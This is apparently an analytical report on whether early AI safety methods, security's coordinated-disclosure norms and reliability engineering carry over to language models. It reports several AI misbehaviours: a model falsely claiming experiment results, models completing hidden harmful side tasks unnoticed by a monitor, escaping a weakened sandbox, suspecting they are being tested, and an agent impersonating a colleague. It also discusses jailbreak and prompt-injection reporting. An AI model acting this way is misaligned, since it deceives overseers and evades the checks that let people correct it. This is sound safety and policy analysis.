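Early interpretability research also concentrated on image classifiers. Many researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. In 2018 a team replaced the learned connections in image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular types of saliency map barely changed, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the classifiers had learned. Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, instead looked inside the networks for units that responded to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head.

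Hendrycks and Woodside gave interpretability their lowest rating for tractability in 2022. They wrote that researchers had never found a solid approach and had missed their own goals, such as finding a function that another person had hidden in a model. In a similar experiment that Anthropic ran three years later, one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using interpretability alongside other methods such as searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

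By April 2026 Anthropic was monitoring Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations on a large scale as part of its checks on training. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it works. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, describes how Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features people can label. The labels included "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

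For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a newer tool that turns an activation into a description in ordinary language. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written, mostly in records from an early version that monitoring had already flagged. In one record, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. The tool described the activations at that point as the model inventing the experiment.

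In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for a technique that could reliably detect when a model's internal representations contradict its output. The browser game is a convincing example because anyone can check that the claim was false, but it is one example that Anthropic picked. The tool's rates of missed lies and false alarms matter much more. Critics also want more than a lie detector. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* includes the complaint that nobody can yet read a model's preferences from its internals, even preferences as simple as a thermostat's.

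Anthropic concluded that the patterns it found weren't signs of significant misalignment. Help Net Security reported that the company also included interpretability in the evidence for its low risk rating of Mythos 5.2. The tools are therefore in use at one leading company, but there is no evidence from either release that an interpretability result could have stopped the release. Most of the methods are newer than 2022, so what has lasted is the interest in what happens inside a network, along with the work of people such as Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research.

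### Preference training

Before preference training was used on chatbots, Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, even though it is hard to write down a reward for that movement.

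Researchers then moved the method to text. By early 2022, OpenAI had used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose answers people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic still pays workers to compare answers, according to the September 2026 card. Whatever its side effects, the method has survived the change from games to language models, and the leading chatbot developers use some version of it. Unlike a test, it can't be binding, because it changes a model instead of producing a result for somebody to act on.

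Hendrycks and Woodside were partly right to expect that a sudden change would wipe out safety methods in reinforcement learning. Large language models transformed that field, and the card has no section on the penalties for side effects that researchers once tested in small grid worlds. Preference training probably survived because it only requires that a person can compare two outputs, whether they come from a robot or a chatbot. The confidence detector needed a fixed list of categories and the standard defences for images needed a limit on each pixel, neither of which fits a chatbot.

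### How well the prediction did

| Line of work | Early methods still in use | Early datasets in the 2026 card | Ideas still in use | People who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | No sign in the card | No | Falling back to something safer | Hendrycks, at the Center for AI Safety |
| Robustness | Training on known attacks | No | Testing against determined attackers | Carlini and Tramèr, on language models |
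| Interpretability | Mostly replaced | No | Studying a network's internal activity | Olah, at Anthropic |
| Preference training | Yes, in changed form | No | Learning from comparisons | Amodei, who runs Anthropic |

Hendrycks and Woodside were right about people, at least in these cases, because researchers who had worked on images and games went on to work on language models, often on closely related problems. Nobody knows how many would have become AI safety researchers anyway.

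Datasets did worse than predicted. The card has no section on the picture collections or games that these four lines used. The best example of a safety dataset that lasted is BBQ, a 2021 bias test from outside these lines, on which Anthropic still reports results. But given what Desai and colleagues found about BBQ, a dataset can stay in use without measuring its subject well.

Preference training is a counterexample to the claim that methods disappear. Ideas lasted even better, though Hendrycks and Woodside didn't include them in their list. But ideas are also the easiest to find in hindsight, because a vague one, such as falling back to something safer, will match almost any later practice.

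Choosing famous lines of work makes safety research look more lasting than it was. Suppose there were 100 lines of safety research in 2016 and 10 are still useful. If 8 of those 10 became famous, along with 12 of the other 90, then 40% of the famous lines are still useful, compared with 10% of all lines. Relying on Anthropic's cards adds another bias, because people who cared about safety founded the company, and some of them had worked on these methods.

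A fairer test would start from a list written before the outcome was known, such as the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and Anthropic's 2026 card has a section on it. The other four don't appear as headings, although some of the card's tests concern related behaviour. Better still, somebody could draw 100 safety papers at random from 2015 to 2018 and check what developers use from each.

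### What stronger models could show

Critics such as Yudkowsky expect safety methods to fail when capability rises, so they care less about whether a tool survives than whether it still works on a much stronger model. Researchers could test this by repeating Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment on each new model with the same tools, chosen in advance. If teams found eight out of ten hidden objectives in one model and still found about eight in each of the next three, more capable ones, that would count against the critics, while a fall to two would support them. Developers would have to avoid training the models against the tools, for the reason Yudkowsky gives.

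Some existing results come close to this. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic tells a model to do a harmful side task along with an ordinary one, while another model watches for anything suspicious. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task unnoticed in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't. Mythos Preview, from April, escaped notice about as often, so monitoring hadn't become less effective between the two. But when the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5.1 escaped notice more often than every other model in the comparison, which is closer to what critics expect. The test has only 24 tasks, too few to settle the matter.

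Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

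Researchers might be able to use interpretability to tell which of the two explanations is right. They could find the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and rerun the same scenarios. If the rate stayed near 3%, the improvement would probably be real, and critics would have to explain why a safety method had worked better on a stronger model. If the rate rose back towards 21%, the model had mostly learned to recognise tests.

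## How far computer security's norms have carried over to AI

A developer can test a model for months and still miss a flaw that an outsider finds on the day of its release. Software companies have the same problem, and over several decades security researchers got them to accept coordinated disclosure, a norm under which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. Many people who test AI models want developers to adopt this norm and the practices that grew up around it.

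### How software companies came to accept reports

Software companies used to treat people who reported flaws as a nuisance or a threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to access computers without authorisation, with no exception for people trying to help the owner. As late as 2005, Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from talking about a flaw in its routers.

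In November 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers, a large share of the internet at the time. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC. The centre receives reports, helps the affected companies agree on fixes, and publishes a warning afterwards.

At first companies had little reason to hurry to fix flaws, since hardly anyone outside knew about them. In 1993 frustrated researchers started a mailing list, Bugtraq, where they published full details. That helped attackers, but it also forced companies to act. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that, as a compromise, it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company had fixed it.

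| Step | How long it took | What pushed it along |
|---|---|---|
| A central place to report flaws | Weeks, in late 1988 | The Morris worm |
| Shared flaw identifiers, called CVEs | 11 years, from CERT/CC's founding to 1999 | Security products used different names for the same flaw |
| A standard deadline | 12 years, from CERT/CC's founding to 2000 | Researchers published flaws that companies had ignored |
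| Bug bounties (payments for reports) | 18 years, from Netscape's in 1995 to Microsoft's first in 2013 | Researchers objected to working for nothing, and other buyers offered money |
| A US government mandate | 32 years, from CERT/CC's founding to a 2020 order to civilian agencies | Trials had worked, starting with the Pentagon's in 2016 |

Only the reporting centre was set up quickly, and it took a disaster to prompt it. Each of the other steps took more than a decade, though few involved difficult technology. Microsoft, for example, could have paid for reports of security flaws in 1996 if it had wanted them. The European Union has since passed laws that require software makers and operators of critical infrastructure to have a disclosure process.

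### What AI companies will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, from model developers to makers of coding assistants. They searched company websites, the main bounty platforms and a standard file in which websites list their security contacts. They found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports but didn't pay for them. The remaining 21 companies only gave a contact.

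Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Model developers did best, with about half mentioning them and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, perhaps partly because such products are harder for outsiders to reach and attack.

Piao and colleagues then counted which kinds of AI flaw the policies accept and which they rule out. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model or steals its contents. A jailbreak gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block, and a hallucination is a false statement the model has made up.

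| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one policy out of seven is 14%.)

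These percentages exclude companies that took no position, so they are easy to misread. The 27% for jailbreaking represents three of 11 policies. Those three companies are about 1% of the 264, and if one more company had taken a position and accepted jailbreak reports, the figure would have been 33%. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact numbers. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or their own intellectual property, but mostly refuse reports about the content of a model's output. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

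Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three types. They called 46 proactive because these companies told researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged reports by offering test guides or separate programmes. Another 29 added AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. The largest type, with 115 companies, was silent about AI. The other 103 were restrictive, meaning they had no channel or, in seven cases, explicitly refused AI reports.

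A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't, but the company had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run programs on a user's computer through prompt injection. The policies therefore show what a researcher can expect before sending a report, but are weaker evidence of how companies respond to one.

The policies also lagged behind research and events. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company clearly said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest policy to mention AI, Tripadvisor's in 2018, excluded it. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of about 320 public incidents involving the companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories,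 so it probably misses security flaws that companies fixed quietly. Some companies may also have accepted reports of AI flaws under their general rules for years before they put this in writing.

Bug bounties have spread to AI quickly by the standards of software. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all had bounties that covered AI products within about a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas Microsoft's first bounty for ordinary software came 18 years after Netscape's. The three companies already had security teams, and Google and Microsoft had bounties they could extend, but none had a similar precedent for handling jailbreaks.

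### One form for many companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, government bodies, incident databases and others. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who find flaws and people who receive the reports.

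Longpre and colleagues found that researchers often didn't know the reporting channels existed, or whether they could report anonymously, which only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed. The systems disagreed about which flaws counted and sorted them into incompatible categories. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields and MITRE's had 53. Yet most forms didn't ask for the model's version or how the reporter had accessed it, which developers need to reproduce a problem. They also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Few of the systems gave any guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

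They propose a shared reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise it shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. It then produces a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security bodies and databases should get it. The reporter decides where to send the report and can download it without leaving a copy on the server.

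FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go to CERT/CC, whose staff can check whether other companies' products share the flaw, contact those companies and issue a CVE identifier. Neither announcement gives the number of real reports received or flaws fixed, and there is no public evidence yet that people rely on the system.

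A better form also can't make a company want the report. If most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, researchers who report one will only be refused sooner. The link to CERT/CC may matter more than the form, because CERT/CC can publish a warning even if the company doesn't want it to.

### Why a model flaw is harder to handle

People disagree about whether AI flaws need rules of their own. One view is that only the consequences matter. If an attacker gets hold of a customer's medical records, the company should fix the flaw whether the attack used a database command or a sentence addressed to a chatbot. This view works well for many prompt injections but less well for a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the user had permission to use the chatbot and the dispute is about what it should have said.

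Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. A programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a few lines of code, but nobody can find the lines in a neural network that make it vulnerable to jailbreaks. OpenAI told researchers that problems with its models were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The long, mostly unsuccessful effort to make image classifiers robust suggests that the difficulty is real.

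Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, reply that security engineers live with unfixable flaws too. One example is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in how modern processors work. Engineers block the known attacks where they can, make new ones harder, and add other layers of protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both work for organisations that do AI safety research, also dispute Google's claim that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, they say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

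Both sides can be right, because a filter around a model may stop a known trick while the model itself remains vulnerable to new ones. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add such a filter for every user at once, which is easier than persuading millions of people to install an update. But once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't get it back.

Disclosure deadlines are harder to justify when there may be no fix. After 45 days, a software company has usually had time to write a patch, and publishing the flaw tells users to install it. If an AI developer has no fix, publishing the full jailbreak mainly helps attackers. But keeping it secret indefinitely would remove the pressure that made companies respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers keep the exact prompts and harmful answers private but describe the problem in general terms after a reasonable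 period.

Even checking a fix takes some statistics, because the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports say how often the bad output appears. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 1% of attempts, each independent of the others. The developer changes something, tries the jailbreak 100 times and sees no failures. If the change had done nothing, the chance of that result would still be

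0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the developer has learned very little. With 300 attempts the chance falls to about 5%. An engineer who patches ordinary software can often run one test and know.

A flaw can also affect many companies at once. Sinha and colleagues describe an attack that extracted training data from OpenAI's models. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Many companies build products on another company's model, so a person who finds a flaw in a travel website's chatbot may not know whether the website or the model's developer can fix it. Computer security has a good solution in CERT/CC, which coordinates between the people who find flaws and the companies affected. It is probably the part of security's reporting system that AI most needs.

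### Identifiers and severity

CVE identifiers let everyone refer to the same flaw by the same number. They work best for products with numbered versions, but hosted AI models often change without visible signs. Longpre and colleagues report only two CVEs related to machine learning. One concerned an email filter that revealed enough about its scores for outsiders to copy it, and the other concerned a prompt injection in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. That count is too low if it is meant to cover AI products generally, since Microsoft's Copilot assistant received a CVE in 2025 for EchoLeak, an attack that used hidden instructions in an email to steal data. But all three are flaws in software built around a model, and a jailbreak of the model itself rarely gets a CVE.

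Security teams also share a scale for how serious a flaw is, while AI developers have mostly used their own. Anthropic, for example, grades jailbreaks in its bounty by an internal rubric and makes the final decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to give low grades. People who hunt for jailbreaks have a reason to want high grades, which bring them more money or prestige. These opposing incentives are a good argument for letting a third party decide.

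Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how broad that ability is, how easy the jailbreak is to weaponize, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic published its version as a draft and asked for criticism. The push for a norm again followed a crisis, beginning after the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over an alleged jailbreak.

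### How red teaming changed its meaning

Red teaming now usually means having people look for ways an AI system fails or can be misused. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, American analysts played the Soviet side in simulations. Later military red teams also challenged their own side's assumptions, for example by arguing against a conclusion everyone else had accepted.

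Computer security took up red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had teams attack classified systems to find their weaknesses. A modern security red team imitates a particular kind of attacker. It agrees on rules with the target organisation, looks for the easiest way in, and may trick an employee or walk through an unlocked door instead of attacking the software. It also tests whether the defenders notice.

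In AI, the term "red teaming" often came to mean typing prompts into a model until it produced something bad. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. All the AI papers involved attacking an AI component, while none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers reported the usual early stages of a security exercise, such as agreeing on its terms or scanning the surrounding system. Companies keep much of this work private, so published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do.

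Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of red teaming in computer security. They argue that attackers take the easiest path, whether through the model or the software around it. A security team with AI specialists could check both, using existing rules and tools. Others fear that this would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast, and prefer separate centres and bounties for AI. Their concern has some basis, since a security specialist may not be able to judge advice about a virus or a chatbot's effect on a depressed teenager. But a mixed team can bring in a biologist or a psychologist, as Sinha and colleagues recommend, while a team that looks only at the model will miss problems such as a stolen password.

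Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that the security profession had already narrowed red teaming by treating it as purely adversarial, and that AI companies narrowed it further to finding flaws in finished models. They want red teams involved from the start of a project, when people can still ask whether it needs AI at all. That would restore the military sense of the term, but it would also make red teaming hard to distinguish from good management, so a company could claim to be doing it when it had only held a meeting.

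Developers now do more than type prompts to test their models. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack safeguards it hadn't yet released, and its recent system cards include tests in which agents encounter hidden instructions or try to escape a sandbox. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that the developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to improve their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Clients can ignore the red team in a security exercise too, but a bank that ignores a warning mostly endangers its own money and customers.

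### Whether researchers can report safely

A safe harbour is a promise that a researcher who acts in good faith won't face legal action. Security researchers waited a long time for one. In 2015 the US government granted a limited exemption from copyright rules that had hindered their work. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That instruction is a policy rather than a law, so a later administration could withdraw it.

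AI researchers have weaker protection than security researchers. Anyone who tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon is probably breaking the company's terms of use, and the company can close their account without going to court. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on harmful outputs of generative AI, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms, not from copyright law.

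Companies can offer protection themselves. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic welcomes good-faith research on weaknesses in its systems. However, a safe harbour clause may not cover flaws that the policy excludes, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. A company's promise also binds only that company, and it can't authorise a researcher to possess illegal images produced during a test.

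Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran programmes that paid for jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted first and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's confidentiality terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. It was unclear whether a participant could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Keeping a working method for misuse secret is sensible, but coordinated disclosure was a compromise because researchers could publish after a deadline, and an agreement with no end date removes that deadline.

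In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he says he got only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much closer to the security norm. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only one kind of harm.

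AI companies know how coordinated disclosure works, because they practise it when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company handles the flaws its models find. The gaps in how developers treat jailbreaks of their own models are therefore unlikely to come from ignorance of the practice.

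### How much developers have adopted

The main AI developers follow computer security's norms for conventional flaws in AI products, such as a bug that exposes another customer's files, but apply them unevenly to flaws in the models themselves. Red teaming has spread furthest, though in a changed form. It is also the only one of these practices with much legal force, because the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. A few companies offer bug bounties for jailbreaks, under rules they set themselves. Shared identifiers for flaws hardly apply to models, and a shared severity scale is still a draft.

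Almost none of this requires a developer to act on an outsider's report. The restriction on Fable 5 shows that a claimed jailbreak can lead to a model being taken off the market, but in that case the government intervened, with no agreed deadline or severity scale to guide it.

Most of the figures on company policies come from 2025, so a simple check would be to repeat the survey by Piao and colleagues on the same 264 companies. If 30 of them accepted jailbreak reports instead of three, the norm would have spread well beyond the leading developers. But companies may not follow their policies, so a better test would be to send the same real but fairly harmless jailbreak to 50 companies, through whatever channel each one offers, and record how many reply, how many fix it and how long they take. This would also show whether Barton-Cooper's unanswered email is typical.

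CERT/CC could provide evidence on whether the norm of coordinated disclosure constrains AI developers. If it published a model flaw on schedule despite a developer's objection, and the developer then fixed the flaw or withdrew a feature, the norm would be working for AI much as it does for software. FLARE-AI could help by publishing how many reports it forwards and what happens to them.

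## How far safety and reliability engineering have carried over to AI

Safety engineers try to find flaws on paper before a product is built, and reliability engineers estimate how often it will fail in use. The two fields overlap a good deal. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer describes reliability engineering as the long-term management of risk from equipment failure, and says it has been a core part of manufacturing since just after the Second World War. People have tried to bring four practices from these fields to AI: hazard analysis, reliability targets, safety cases and confidential incident reporting.

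### Hazard analysis on a refund chatbot

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, showed two safety engineering methods to people who work on machine learning. In the older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider how each part of a product could fail. They have used it on the space shuttle and American nuclear plants.

Suppose an airline applies FMEA to a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. The team lists the chatbot's tasks, how it could fail at each one, and the possible causes and effects of each failure. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it would be to catch. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. The scores below are invented.

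| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of catching it | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes up a refund rule | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| It reveals another customer's details | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| It goes offline | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

(Rismani and colleagues describe the third scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but it has to run the other way if a high number is to mean a high risk.)

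The first failure in the table happened to Air Canada. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages. If the chatbot had to show the official rule beside every answer, the team might lower the likelihood to 2 and the difficulty to 4, which would bring the number down to 48.

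Multiplying rough scores can mislead, though. A failure that could kill people, with a severity of 10, a likelihood of 1 and a difficulty of 4, scores only 40. A team that ranked failures by score would keep improving the refund answers before looking at this one.

The newer method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed to find accidents in which no part fails. The airline's team would start by listing the losses it wants to prevent, such as a customer paying for a ticket because of bad advice. Next it would draw a diagram of who or what controls whom. The policy team writes the rules, the chatbot passes them on to customers, and the policy team learns from complaints how well this is working. For each of these actions, the team would ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or the wrong length. Finally, it would work out how each problem could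 arise.

For example, the policy team might shorten the refund period on Monday while the chatbot's copy of the rules updates only on Friday. Every part works as designed, but customers get bad advice for four days. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give a similar example in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, where a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. They would keep failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) but extend it beyond the model to cover how an agent uses its tools and memory, whether it stays within its authority, and the people and other agents around it.

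### What practitioners made of the methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using examples from outside AI, and asked how it would work on a system the interviewee had already assessed.

Most participants liked the structure. They had no agreed definition of risk, and their methods varied from project to project. Some already did exercises that resembled failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) appealed to them because it includes the people around a system, but it looked harder to learn.

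Many of the obstacles they described came from how companies work rather than from the methods. Companies reward product teams for launches, so a review that might delay one is unwelcome. Some reviews were optional. People who found a risk often couldn't make anybody fix it, and it wasn't always clear who was responsible for things like test datasets. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

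Other obstacles came from the technology. An engineer can list the parts of a car tyre, but a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside the network. One researcher said nobody could tell whether some future harms were 10% or 90% likely, which makes a likelihood score little more than a guess. Participants also didn't see how to analyse a model with no defined use.

These were first impressions from people who had no background in safety engineering, and who were a receptive audience because finding risks was their job. An earlier study of eight practitioners, by Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues, had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Rismani and several of her co-authors later applied both methods themselves to text-to-image models, covering how data is prepared, how one model is combined with others, and how the finished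 product is used. With each method, they found social and ethical hazards as well as technical faults. But they were researchers with time to do the analysis. It is still unknown whether a product team with a deadline would do it, and whether fewer people would be harmed if it did.

### Why 99% can be a poor score

Industries whose failures can kill people set strict reliability targets. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long to check just by flying the plane, so engineers combine tests of the parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together.

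AI agents need high reliability for a more ordinary reason, which is that their tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has two nines of reliability per step. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it falls below half at the 69th step. To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, the agent needs a reliability per step of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, so the developer has to cut the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.01%. Confirming this reliability by testing takes about 30,000 steps in a row without a mistake, by the same statistics as for checking a jailbreak fix.

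A second check can help, but often by less than people expect. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. The share that both miss is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second check misses half of the faults that got past the first, together they miss 5%. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing and they still miss 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a company that has one copy of a model review another copy's work shouldn't multiply their error rates.

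### Whether agents have a failure rate

The calculation for 100 steps assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at every step and never repairs a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate might fit real agents fairly well, using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. With a constant failure rate, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

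A constant failure rate also implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a bigger gap, with the 80% tasks only a sixth to a quarter as long. METR didn't have enough data to measure task lengths with confidence at a 95% success rate, let alone at the rates aviation requires.

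Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure in every hour, and the other half a 50% chance. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. In the third hour, about 19% of the remaining attempts fail, because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate for each kind of task stays constant.

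Zhao proposes running the same task several times and measuring how often the runs agree. For five leading models in an older set of METR data, and under assumptions that the data can't verify, this method pointed to a failure rate that rises during a task. In a newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Researchers have now found a constant, a falling and a possibly rising failure rate in much the same data, so an engineer wouldn't use these findings to plan maintenance.

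Failed runs give another reason to doubt that steps are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failures of systems in which several agents work together. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistake before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In one example of the problem, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its errors across those turns were not independent of one another. However, an AI model did all the annotation for this study, and because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

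### Measuring consistency

Even without a stable failure rate, researchers can measure how consistently an agent behaves. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the tasks in a customer service test on a single attempt in 2024, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% (0.61⁸) on all eight. So the model could do some tasks dependably, and customers would want to know which ones.

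Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, with five attempts at each task. One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency, the average across tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The first always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, so it scores 1. The second solves every task in four attempts out of five, so it scores 0.36. A company can give the first agent the tasks it is good at and leave the rest to a person. It has to check everything the second one does.

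Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists model accuracy from 17% to 80% and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate model still scored 0.80 for consistency, mostly because it failed the same tasks each time. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models tested, lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 overall consistency on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. Overall consistency also includes whether the model works in a similar way and at a similar cost each time.

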